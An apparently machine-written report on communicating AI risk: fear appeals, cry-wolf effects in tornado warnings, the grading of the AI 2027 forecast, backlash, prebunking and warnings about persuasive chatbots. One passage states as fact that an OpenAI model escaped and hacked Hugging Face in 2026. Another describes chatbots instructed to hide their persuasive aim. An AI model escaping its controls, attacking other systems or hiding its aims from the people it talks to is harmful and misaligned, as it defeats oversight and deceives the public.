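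The doom message also appeared to lower policy support among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate. An AI campaign could miss a similar effect if it judged a frightening video by how often people offered to share it, because the people who share a warning may not be the ones put off by it. Intuition is also an unreliable guide, because in a linked study neither academics nor members of the public predicted the treatments' effect on tree planting in the United States better than simple rules such as assuming no effect.

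### Acting without believing

MIRI's strategy treats belief as both necessary and sufficient for action. The tree-planting data count against belief being necessary, at least for small acts. Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, analysed data from 51,224 people in the same trial. They split each country's participants into a more liberal half and a more conservative half. In the control group, the liberal half averaged 80.7 out of 100 on belief in climate change and the conservative half 74.2, but liberals planted 5.02 trees on average and conservatives 5.09.

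The researchers attribute this to conservatives who acted without believing, rather than to liberals who failed to act on their beliefs. People like trees for many reasons, and some may have completed the pages because they were conscientious or wanted to help the researchers. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues cite farmers who similarly adopt environmentally friendly practices although they doubt that humans cause climate change.

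Even so, people in the full trial who supported climate policies more strongly planted more trees, whichever treatment they had received. Support may lead to effort, or agreeable and patient people may be more likely both to rate the policies highly and to finish tasks.

The same could happen with AI. An engineer who doubts that AI threatens humanity might still report a security flaw to protect the company's reputation, though people are unlikely to support a worldwide halt for reasons like that.

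### Insurance against rare disasters

Flood insurance is a simpler case, because the danger is familiar and homeowners who buy it get the benefit themselves. Even so, most people don't buy it. Only 17% of homeowners in the area devastated by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had flood insurance, according to Kunreuther, Botzen and colleagues (2023) in *Insuring against catastrophic risks*. The storm caused $85 billion of flood damage in the United States. The other 83% had not necessarily misjudged the risk, since some may have found the premiums too high or expected the government to help.

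One explanation for the low figure is that people ignore a danger when its probability falls below some threshold. A 1% chance of a flood this year can seem too small to matter, even though a family that stays in the house for 30 years has about a 26% chance of at least one flood (1 − 0.99³⁰).

Researchers have tested this restatement, called broad bracketing, in experiments with real money at stake. It can lead people to take more precautions without changing any of the facts. It also addresses the homeowner's mistake of considering each year's risk separately and dismissing it each time.

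Bradt (2019) reports that people tend either to neglect unlikely dangers or to give them too much weight, depending in part on their emotions, their past experience, and how the risk is described. A homeowner who has just seen a neighbour's house flood may worry more than the odds justify.

Campaigners on AI already use broad bracketing, which means stating a risk over a long period instead of a single year. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade corresponds to a little over 1% a year, if the risk is the same each year. The typical American in Coleman's study put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, which on the same assumption is about 0.07% a year. P(doom) often has no deadline, so campaigners can't make it sound more alarming by choosing a longer period. Few people who worry about AI expect the risk to be the same each year, and someone who thinks most of the danger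 lies in the next ten years would mislead an audience by presenting it as spread over a century.

Governments and insurers can also protect people who neglect a risk. In France, Portugal, Switzerland and Iceland, insurers bundle flood cover with cover for other natural hazards, so a homeowner can be protected without thinking about floods. AI regulation would protect the public in a similar way. Campaigners don't need every citizen to take precautions, but they do need enough citizens or officials to want regulation.

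### Why concern about AI may not produce action

Someone who finishes an article about extinction has no obvious next step, unlike a person worried about floods, who can call an insurer, or Hackenburg's participants, who had a petition in front of them. They could write to a legislator, give money, join a protest or change career, but they have to choose one and find out how to do it. Many will put it off and forget. Helping people plan when and how to act was among the most effective strategies in Hackenburg's second experiment, even though signing the petition took only a minute. It might matter more for actions people have to remember to take later, such as making a phone call the next morning.

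More information about the problem is unlikely to fill this gap. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a later comparison of climate messages, describes a test of the carbon-footprint calculators that environmental agencies promote. Telling people the size of their own footprint did not motivate them to change their behaviour, but other approaches did better. An AI campaign could instead end its warning with the name of a bill, a telephone number and two sentences to say on the call.

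Another obstacle is that one person has little influence over AI. One of the eight strategies Hackenburg's team tested was giving people evidence that individual actions have measurable results. It made people more likely to sign, but it was not among the top three strategies. People may not ask whether an act will make a difference when it takes a minute and costs nothing. They are more likely to ask before giving up a month's salary, and the team did not test anything that expensive.

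People may also leave the problem to others. Nearly everyone in Coleman's study thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction, but they may have expected scientists and governments to do it. Warnings from famous researchers could encourage this expectation, since they show that clever people are paying attention. A campaigner could test the idea by telling half of an audience how few people work on the problem and comparing how much each half donates.

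People may also fail to act on the probabilities they state. In some polls, respondents call extinction a real possibility but rank AI low among their concerns, which is some evidence for this. Everyday behaviour is a poor test, though. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% can consistently save for a pension, because the pension will be useful in the other 90% of cases and spending the money early would not prevent the catastrophe.

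A better test would offer people a choice that should depend on their P(doom). Researchers could ask for that estimate, pay people a bonus, and let them give some of it to an organisation that works to reduce AI risk, as Hackenburg's team did for other causes. If people who answered 20% gave no more than people who answered 1%, even after allowing for differences in income and in trust in the organisation, a warning that raised someone's estimate from 1% to 20% would probably not change how much they gave.

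## What happens when a warning is repeated and the disaster does not come?

People sometimes respond less to warnings after earlier ones prove false, but studies of weather warnings disagree about how often this happens. If a year passes without the disaster, people should lose little trust in a warner who gave it a modest chance of happening that year, but a lot in one who was nearly sure it would. Nobody knows how well either point applies to AI. Kestin and Soares, AI Impacts, Roniger, and Hoes and Gilardi did not follow anyone through repeated warnings.

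### Familiarity, fatigue and distrust

Repeating a warning could affect an audience in three ways. First, it may make the claim more believable, because people can mistake familiarity for truth. "AI could kill everyone" might sound less outlandish on the tenth hearing than on the first, even to someone who has learned nothing new. Second, people may grow tired of the subject and stop listening, even if they still believe what they have heard. This is called message fatigue. Third, people may respond less to new warnings after earlier ones proved false, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

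Unlike audience fatigue, the cry-wolf effect requires a disaster that failed to arrive. A campaigner who repeats a warning every day for a week may bore people, but few will decide so soon that the danger was imaginary. The two problems also need different remedies. A tired audience might respond to a new speaker or a few months of silence, while a distrustful one would want to see the warner get something right. If a poll found falling interest in AI risk, researchers couldn't tell whether fatigue or distrust was the cause unless they also asked people whether they still believed in the danger.

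People may also have a limited capacity for worry, so that a war or a recession makes them worry less about AI. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines did little to reduce concern about AI's present harms, which is evidence against a strict version of this idea. But both worries were about AI, so the finding doesn't show whether worrying about something else would reduce worry about AI.

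### Tornado warnings that come to nothing

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter used casualty records from 1986 onwards to compare parts of the country with different false-alarm rates. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common, even after the economists allowed for how frequent and strong the tornadoes were and how much notice people had. This is some of the best evidence for a cry-wolf effect because it is based on casualties instead of opinions. However, the study is observational, so places with high false-alarm rates may differ in ways the analysis missed.

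Reducing false alarms by issuing fewer warnings also means missing more real disasters. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters had set a higher threshold for warnings in recent years but had not become more skilful, so they missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons still thought it worth reducing false alarms.

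Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such harm. They surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States in 2016 and matched the answers to each county's tornado warning record over the previous five years. In the average respondent's county, 87% or 88% of warnings had been false, and about 30% of respondents lived where every warning had been false. People guessed on average that 39% were false, and their guesses were unrelated to their county's true rate. Neither that rate nor the county's number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken action, such as sheltering, after an alert.

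People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. Each extra percentage point in their estimate of the false alarm rate went with about 0.8% higher odds of acting. People who follow the weather closely may both notice more false alarms and take more precautions, which would produce this pattern even if false alarms did not make anyone more likely to act.

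Respondents said that when a warning came to nothing, they mostly felt relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning itself. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 44% said it would make them more critical. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have expected to be more critical and still more likely to follow directions.

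These answers are limited because people reported their own behaviour and the survey could not include anyone who ignored a warning and died. False-alarm rates were also high almost everywhere, so there were few counties with low rates to compare with the others.

Lim and colleagues summarise other surveys, which had mixed results. Trainor and colleagues questioned 804 people and found less protective action in counties with more false alarms, although people there could not say how common the false alarms were. Ripberger and colleagues found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service. Lindell and colleagues found a small drop in people's expectation that they would take shelter at once, but it could have been due to chance. Trainor's team concluded that most research on hazards shows no cry-wolf effect.

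Warnings about AI differ from tornado warnings in two ways. People in the southeastern states know that tornadoes are real because some strike there, whereas nobody has seen an AI system cause human extinction, so repeated false alarms about AI might do more damage. But everyone can tell within hours that a tornado warning was false, while most AI warnings have no deadline and can't clearly be shown to be false.

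### Why stating a probability helps

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, studied false alarms in an experiment where participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. They saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and a recommendation from a decision aid. If they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a large penalty. The researchers varied between groups how often the aid recommended salt on nights that turned out mild.

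*Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (InsuranceNewsNet, 2015), a reprinted press release, describes an experiment with 354 participants that found a moderate cry-wolf effect. People made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low. Reducing the rate slightly made no clear difference to whether they followed the advice. When the forecast included a probability, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

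A warning can be right to give even if the disaster probably won't happen. Suppose salting the roads costs a town $1,000 and an untreated freeze causes $10,000 of accidents. Salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze is above 10%. The town should therefore salt on nights with an 11% chance, even though about nine in ten of those nights will stay above freezing. Residents who were told only "salt the roads tonight" will remember a long run of mistakes, but if they were told "there is an 11% chance of ice", freezes will be about as rare as they expected.

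Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% has the same kind of reason to raise the alarm, and will probably also see nothing happen. If they leave out the number, listeners may think they are predicting a catastrophe. The experiment is only a rough guide to warnings about AI, because its participants saw the result of every decision within minutes and could learn from real freezes as well as false alarms.

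### How much trust a quiet year should cost

Suppose a listener thinks a warner is equally likely to be informed or alarmist. The chance of disaster is 10% a year if the warner is informed and 0.1% if the warner is alarmist. After a period without disaster, the listener should compare how likely that period was under each possibility and revise the odds using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence.

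The chance of five quiet years is 59% if the warner is informed (0.9⁵) and 99.5% if the warner is alarmist (0.999⁵). The listener's belief that the warner is informed should therefore fall from 50% to 0.590 ÷ (0.590 + 0.995), or about 37%. If the warner had instead given a 90% chance of disaster within one year, a single quiet year would lower that belief from 50% to 0.100 ÷ (0.100 + 0.999), or about 9%, because a quiet year would have only a 10% chance if the warner were informed.

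| Forecast | Quiet years since | Chance of this if the warner is informed | Chance if alarmist | Belief that the warner is informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% each year | 1 | 90% | 99.9% | 47% |
| 10% each year | 5 | 59% | 99.5% | 37% |
| 10% each year | 10 | 35% | 99.0% | 26% |
| 10% each year | 22 | 10% | 97.8% | 9% |
| 90% within one year | 1 | 10% | 99.9% | 9% |

The confident warner loses as much trust after one year without a disaster as the cautious one loses after 22. After five such years, the cautious warner's listener should put the chance of disaster in the sixth year at about 3.8%, down from 5% at the start, which is still a good reason to take precautions.

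Real listeners may lose trust faster than this. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes research in which people judged rare events less likely after learning about them from experience than after reading a description. Someone who has lived through five years without a disaster may therefore think the risk is lower than the arithmetic implies.

The example also assumes that the danger is the same every year. A warner who expects the risk to grow as AI becomes more capable would lose even less trust, because they expected the early years to be quiet. Critics can fairly complain that such a warning is hard to prove wrong. If the disaster is extinction, the listener could never have observed anything except survival, and philosophers disagree about how much survival should then count as evidence of safety.

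### Predictions of the end of the world

People can live through a flood and see that the warning was right, but nobody would be left to see that a warning of extinction was right. The public record of extinction warnings can therefore contain only warnings that failed and warnings that are still undecided. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, make this point about apocalyptic forecasts in general, which they say people observe "only in their failure".

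*The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021) collected 79 forecasts of a climate apocalypse, the earliest from 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed, and all 48 predictions were wrong. This record doesn't show how well the forecasters understood the climate, because anyone alive to check a prediction that the world will end will find that it failed. The failures are more informative where someone predicted a catastrophe that people would have survived.

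Rode argues in Labroots (2021) that a string of such failures can undermine trust in the underlying science. That is plausible, but he and Fischbeck measured how widely the forecasts appeared online, not how much people trusted them. Forecasts that included uncertainty appeared less widely, and scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did. The public is therefore more likely to see confident forecasts, which should also damage trust the most when their dates pass. Fischbeck complained that many of the failed forecasts included no uncertainty about the date.

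People who issue warnings can avoid this by giving no date. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim. Years without a disaster can neither refute nor support it while nobody has built a superintelligence, so readers have to judge the argument without a track record. Rode advised scientists to make smaller predictions first and let people see those come true.

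### What believers do when a date passes

People who have committed to a prediction might respond differently from the general public. The best-known study of this is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They joined a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, who predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. When neither came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

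The psychologists reported that believers who had shunned publicity then went looking for converts. They attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a belief conflicts with something else they know. Someone who has given up a career for a prophecy might find it easier to persuade others to believe it than to admit the mistake. If believers usually behave this way, failed predictions would make AI campaigners more zealous.

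Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, argues from the researchers' own archived notes that the book's famous account is largely false. Martin's followers were already recruiting before the predicted date. They had published her prophecy in a magazine, planned a book of her teachings and tried hard to convert visiting teenagers. The group broke up after the prophecy failed. Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine in 1955 that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically". Her later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which mentions the flood.

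The researchers also helped produce the behaviour they described. Group members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, which left her in despair. She wrote the message about God's mercy only after he returned and declared that his doubts had gone. Another observer pretended to receive messages from extraterrestrials.

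Studies of other groups mostly support Kelly. Researchers who watched a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group after failed predictions found no lasting surge of conviction or recruiting, and the Baha'i group shrank. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed dates reduced recruiting. But Melton argued in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985) that failed predictions tend to strengthen religious groups. Kelly replies that groups that survive are easier to find and study than those that vanish. Kelly also says that of the five groups Melton presented as survivors, two fell apart at once, one lost many members and one can't be traced.

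Kelly concedes that Martin's followers acted as if they still believed for several days. Martin and her two closest followers gave up the date but kept believing in messages from space long afterwards. An AI campaigner whose deadline passes could likewise drop the date and keep the underlying belief, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a new date was an excuse or an honest correction. They could judge better if the campaigner had said beforehand what to check and then published the results.

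### AI 2027, a dated forecast that its authors checked

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over the work of programming and then become superintelligent over the course of 2027. In February 2026 the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable prediction it calculated a pace, where 1 meant that progress was on schedule and 0.5 that it was half as fast.

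Overall, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. One of the largest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The group judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on schedule, but it had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals and now estimated the lead at two months or less.

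The group reached the 65% figure by averaging its results by category, because seven of its 15 predictions concerned computing power. Counting each prediction equally would have made the forecast look better, with an average of 75%. The length of coding task that AI systems could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph it had published, which contained an error. The group also graded its own forecast, which leaves room for leniency. One reader objected that it had marked a prediction about "frequently" updated models as correct without having defined the word.

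The group then used its results to revise the dates. The scenario was published about 21 months before the start of 2027, when it predicted AI would begin taking over programming. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months of progress take about 32 months, which moves the beginning of the takeover to late 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group put the jump to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. These dates are based on progress up to the end of 2025, so faster or slower progress in 2026 would change them again.

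Many people will remember only the year in the title of *AI 2027*. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, and that a scenario this detailed gives up some likelihood to be specific. *Introducing AI 2027*, the blog post announcing it, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". If 2027 passes without the events in the scenario, a listener who took the title as a firm prediction has reason to lose most of their trust in the authors, while one who took it as one possible path has reason to lose only a little.

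Other people's failed predictions may also make those who warn about AI risk less credible. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum post, rates that prediction as mostly false. Musk has also warned that AI is dangerous, and audiences may not distinguish warnings about danger from predictions about capability.

A good forecasting record can help in the same way. According to the post announcing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo published a five-year forecast in 2021, and most of it came true. Two of the errors the post lists were events that came sooner than he expected. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025, and the United States restricted chip exports to China about two years earlier than he forecast.

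### Partial confirmation

If someone who warns of extinction forecasts AI progress correctly, that suggests they understand how fast AI is improving, but not that an advanced system would turn against people. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out on an online forum that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. Progress could match the AI 2027 scenario on every measure even if the scenario is wrong about how AI systems behave.

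Smaller incidents come closer to testing that account. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI model escaped and went on to hack Hugging Face. Suppose the cautious warner in the example above had said that such an incident was likely. Suppose also that the incident had a 60% chance of happening if the warner was informed, but only 20% if the warner was alarmist. After five quiet years and then one incident, the listener's belief would rise from 37% to about 64%, above where it began. These percentages are invented, but they show how one partial confirmation could outweigh years in which nothing happened.

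Someone who warns of an AI disaster has to name the kind of incident in advance, because so many AI systems are in use that anyone looking for a worrying story afterwards will always find one. Sceptics have to be specific too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), which argues that the scenario is far off the mark, predicted that nothing "particularly scary" would happen by the end of 2027. Both sides could claim that the same break-in proved them right, unless they had agreed beforehand on what would count as scary.

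## Do warnings provoke backlash, and can people be prepared to resist them?

Warnings seldom push people's beliefs in the opposite direction, but they can irritate people or make them distrust the speaker, which weakens the warning. People are also harder to persuade if they have already heard a rebuttal or know that someone wants to persuade them. Both the people who warn about AI and their critics can use this.

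### Four reactions that people call backlash

People use the word "backlash" for several reactions that mean different things for a campaign. If a newspaper printed an essay demanding a halt to AI development, one reader might become less worried about AI, another might resent the author's commanding tone, and a third might decide that the author must be selling something. A technology firm might hire a lobbyist because it feared the essay would influence Congress. The reader who resented the tone may still believe the essay, and the firm's lobbying may be a sign that the essay is working.

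| Reaction | What would show it | Evidence for AI warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief moves the wrong way | People who read the warning worry less than a comparison group | Measured: average estimates of the danger rose slightly or barely changed |
| Resentment of pressure (reactance) | Readers feel angrier, or argue back more, than after a gentler message | Asserted, by analogy with health and climate messages |
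| Distrust of the speaker | Readers rate the author or the text as less credible | Measured in part: Roniger's readers found her frightening article less credible than the others |
| Organised opposition | Firms or groups campaign against what the warning demands | Firms do lobby, but how much of this is a response to warnings is uncertain |

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, define backlash in belief as occurring when a message leaves someone further from the view it argues for than they would have been without it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message, so researchers compare the average beliefs of people who received it and people who didn't. If the message moves the average away from the view it argues for, at least some people must have backlashed. An experiment can therefore show that backlash happens,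 but it can't rule it out for everyone, because the average can move towards that view even if a few people backlash.

By this definition, the tests of AI warnings show little sign of backlash, because average concern about catastrophe rose or barely moved except when AI Impacts added counterarguments. A small group of AI enthusiasts could still have become keener on AI without changing these averages much. Researchers can find such a group only if they identify it before the experiment and analyse it separately, as political scientists have done in studies of factual corrections.

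### The rise and decline of the backfire effect

Much of the fear of backlash goes back to an experiment on 130 American students, described in *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). In autumn 2005 the students read a mock news report in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. For some students, the report included a correction saying that an official inquiry had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. The students were then asked whether they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before the invasion. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who saw no correction agreed, compared with 64% of those who saw one. Among everyone else, the correction lowered agreement from 22% to 13%.

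Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect. They suggested that people who meet an unwelcome fact think of arguments against it, and may end up with more reasons for their old belief than they started with. That is plausible, but if equal numbers of conservatives read each version, the rise from 32% to 64% amounts to about five people. When the researchers repeated the experiment in revised form in spring 2006, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons. The result may have changed because the Bush administration had by then moved away from weapons as its reason for the war, or because the researchers had simplified the wording of the question.

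The backfire effect still became famous, and other researchers looked for it. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people on 52 issues, including polarised issues where backfire should be most likely. They found no correction that backfired.

Guess and Coppock ran three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They asked people for their views, then showed them evidence or videos, and analysed supporters and opponents separately. Of the 24 effects they estimated, 23 went in the direction of the information, and 11 were statistically significant. The gun-control experiment began about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, during a heated national debate. Even then, evidence against stricter gun laws lowered support for them by about eight percentage points among people who had favoured them.

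In the death-penalty experiment, Guess and Coppock revisited a well-known 1979 study in which students on both sides read the same mixed evidence and reported more extreme views afterwards. They used similar material but varied how much of it favoured each side. Supporters and opponents responded almost identically. In both groups, belief that the death penalty deters crime was about one point higher on a seven-point scale after the most favourable evidence than after the least favourable.

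Poor survey questions can also make corrections appear to backfire. If a question is vague, people may answer it differently each time, and anyone whose answer happens to move the wrong way after a correction will seem to have reacted against it. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The backfire effect after correcting misinformation is strongly associated with reliability*, found that apparent backfire was closely tied to how reliable the questions were. Estimates of P(doom) may be especially prone to this problem, since few people have a settled figure in mind.

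Guess and Coppock mention some exceptions. In some experiments, correcting a false belief about vaccines made wary people less willing to vaccinate, and in another, some climate messages had the opposite of the intended effect on Republicans. But Nyhan has changed his emphasis. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he calls backfire "extremely rare in practice" and argues that false beliefs survive mainly because corrections wear off and politicians keep repeating the false claims. For example, after Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the number had fallen back to its earlier level.

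These studies mostly concern facts that people could look up. A prediction about AI is easier to reject, because experts dispute it and nobody can check it yet. Even so, the research suggests that campaigners should worry less about backlash than about listeners forgetting the warning within months and hearing from politicians they trust that there is nothing to fear.

### How much does resentment cost?

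Reactance is when people get angry and argue back because a message seems to threaten their freedom to choose. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pools 33 studies, some of which compared controlling language with gentler wording. Controlling language made people angrier (r = 0.21) and increased reactance overall (r = 0.20). If the groups were equal in size, correlations of this size mean a difference of about 0.4 SD. Angrier people were less persuaded (r = −0.23).

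Multiplying the two correlations for anger gives a rough estimate of how much controlling language reduces persuasion. If it affected persuasion only through anger, the effect would be 0.21 × −0.23, or about −0.05, which is a loss of roughly 0.1 SD. The true reduction may be larger, because people also think of objections without getting angry. It may instead be smaller, because people who already disagree with a message are more likely to be angry at it, and that disagreement may explain some of the link between anger and failed persuasion. By comparison, the average fear appeal in Tannenbaum's meta-analysis had a positive effect of 0.29 SD.

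*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed 35 health studies with 10,658 participants and found broadly the same pattern, though results varied a good deal between studies. Controlling messages typically use words such as "must" and "have to", while gentler ones use "could" or "consider" (Petrova, 2026, *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*). Adding more forceful phrases to a message did not predict a stronger reaction.

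Messages about what people stood to lose provoked no more anger or reactance than messages about what they stood to gain. People may therefore resent orders more than gloomy content, although the comparison rests on few results, and losing one's health is a much milder prospect than everyone dying. "AI could kill everyone" describes a danger, while "you must stop using chatbots" tells the reader what to do. A call for a worldwide halt falls somewhere between them, because it is addressed to companies, but people who rely on AI at work and engineers who build it might feel that it takes something away from them.

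Climate campaigners often tell people that nearly all climate scientists agree, much as AI campaigners point to the eminent signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement. *Psychological Reactance From Reading Basic Facts on Climate Change* (2019) reports that this message produced reactance only among people who questioned climate change, particularly Republicans. Other researchers repeated the test with 6,301 American adults and found no such reaction among Republicans, conservatives or people dismissive of climate change. The title of *Climate change consensus messages cause reactance* (2023) suggests that researchers still disagreed.

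Even if the message caused some resentment, it still worked on average. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), an experiment with 10,527 people, it reduced misperceptions of the consensus by 0.47 SD and slightly raised belief in climate change. The study of cigarette labels also found that resentment doesn't always stop people from acting.

### How inoculation works

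Inoculation is a deliberate attempt to make people resistant to persuasion. The psychologist William McGuire developed the theory in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. Inoculation gives people a weakened version of an argument, together with a rebuttal, before they meet the argument at full strength. Researchers now often call this prebunking.

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tried it on American voters around the 2024 presidential election:

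1. The researchers asked 5,432 registered voters how far they believed various rumours about election fraud.
2. A randomly chosen group then read an article, or talked to a chatbot, that rebutted rumours about either voter rolls or illegal voting. AI had written both the article and the chatbot's material. The control group received material on other subjects, such as making a plan to vote.
3. Everyone read two real news articles containing the rumours, such as a claim that thousands of dead people were registered in New Mexico.
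4. The researchers asked again how far people believed the rumours, and put the question to 4,385 people once more after the election, between one and three weeks later.

The rebuttals reduced belief in the rumours both times, and articles did about as well as chatbots. They also reduced belief in rumours they had not addressed, an effect called umbrella protection. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a paper on teaching people about the failings of AI, reports that Banas and Rains found the same effect in a 2010 meta-analysis.

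Umbrella protection could matter a great deal for AI risk, because someone who has heard a rebuttal of one bad argument for the danger may also resist better arguments that the rebuttal didn't address. Inoculation can also reach very large audiences cheaply. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* describes a field experiment in which researchers used YouTube ads to show about 5.4 million users 90-second videos about manipulative techniques, such as scapegoating and emotional language.

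### Better judgement or general suspicion?

People who reject a false story after inoculation may have become better at telling true stories from false ones, or they may have started to distrust all stories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people believe 80% of true stories and 60% of false ones before inoculation, and only 40% of the false ones afterwards. If they still believe 80% of the true ones, their judgement has improved. If they now believe 60% of the true ones, the gap between true and false is still 20 points, so they have only become more suspicious. Researchers can't distinguish these outcomes if they ask only about false stories.

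Linegar and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis by van der Linden, Simchon and Lewandowsky, which found that inoculation helps people tell reliable from unreliable information. Sander van der Linden helped to develop prebunking and is an author of both papers, so a check by researchers less invested in the method would be valuable. The election experiment also offers some support, because voters' trust in elections rose before election day, when it would probably have fallen if the rebuttals had made them suspicious of everything. The rise mostly faded after the result, when voters' trust tends to depend on whether their candidate won.

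This question is harder to settle for AI. Researchers know that some election rumours are false, so they can count a drop in belief as an improvement. Nobody can yet show whether the claim that AI may kill everyone is true, so an experimenter can't say whether a listener who resists it is judging well. Narrower claims would be easier to test. Researchers could show people accurate and invented reports of AI systems misbehaving, and see whether inoculation makes them reject only the invented ones.

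### A short warning about persuasive chatbots

People who know that a speaker wants to persuade them may resist the argument even if they haven't heard a rebuttal. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their view on a political question and then talked with an AI system that tried to change it. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy. In the other, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 subjects, such as whether the country needs more emphasis on traditional family ties.

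Before the conversation, some participants read a few sentences saying that AI systems can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can instruct these systems to persuade or manipulate. The warning reduced the change in participants' views by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the system would take, but this made no detectable difference.

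In one of the pooled analyses, the warning reduced the conversations' effect by about two points on a 100-point scale, which sounds smaller than the percentage reduction because the conversations had not moved people far to begin with. In the second experiment alone, the general warning's effect was just short of statistical significance. Orchinik and Rand released the paper on 18 September 2026, before peer review.

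A demand effect is also possible. The control group read no warning, while the other participants had just been told that a machine might manipulate them. Some of those warned may have been persuaded a little but kept their original answer to avoid looking gullible. In the housing experiment, the researchers also asked which of two organisations should receive a $100 donation, but they combined this choice with four opinion questions.

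The warning did not detectably reduce people's trust in AI in general. But the political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides, so the experiments can't show whether people would also have resisted a chatbot that was telling them something true and important. Orchinik and Rand say researchers still need to find ways to make people more discerning without making them more sceptical of everything.

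In Hackenburg's petition experiments, the system had instructions to hide its aim. An honest campaign that used chatbots to argue that AI is dangerous would disclose its aim, and might lose some of the persuasive effect by doing so. A plain statement such as "this chatbot will argue that AI is dangerous" might reduce the effect less than Orchinik and Rand's text, which also mentioned possible bias and manipulation.

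### "Doomers", science fiction and marketing

Critics call people who warn about AI "doomers", compare their scenarios to science fiction, or dismiss talk of extinction as marketing for powerful products. Each of these could, in its own way, prepare an audience to resist a warning it has not yet heard.

The comparison with science fiction is closest to McGuire's method. A critic might state a weak version of the argument and rebut it by saying, "They think robots will rise up and hate us, but software has no feelings." A listener who later hears the usual version, in which an AI system kills people while pursuing some other goal, without hating anyone, may feel they have already heard the answer. Inoculation doesn't depend on the argument being wrong, so it could work just as well against a sound warning. Still, few of the Americans who disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement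 dismissed it as science fiction. Either the comparison has persuaded few people, or those it has persuaded give other reasons.

Calling someone a "doomer" labels the person without rebutting the warning. The label may make people embarrassed to accept the warning, because doing so would put them in a group that others mock. Nyhan advises preventing false claims from becoming attached to group identities, because people defend such claims out of loyalty once they are. Disbelief in AI risk could become part of a group identity in the same way if one political party adopted "doomer" as an insult for the other.

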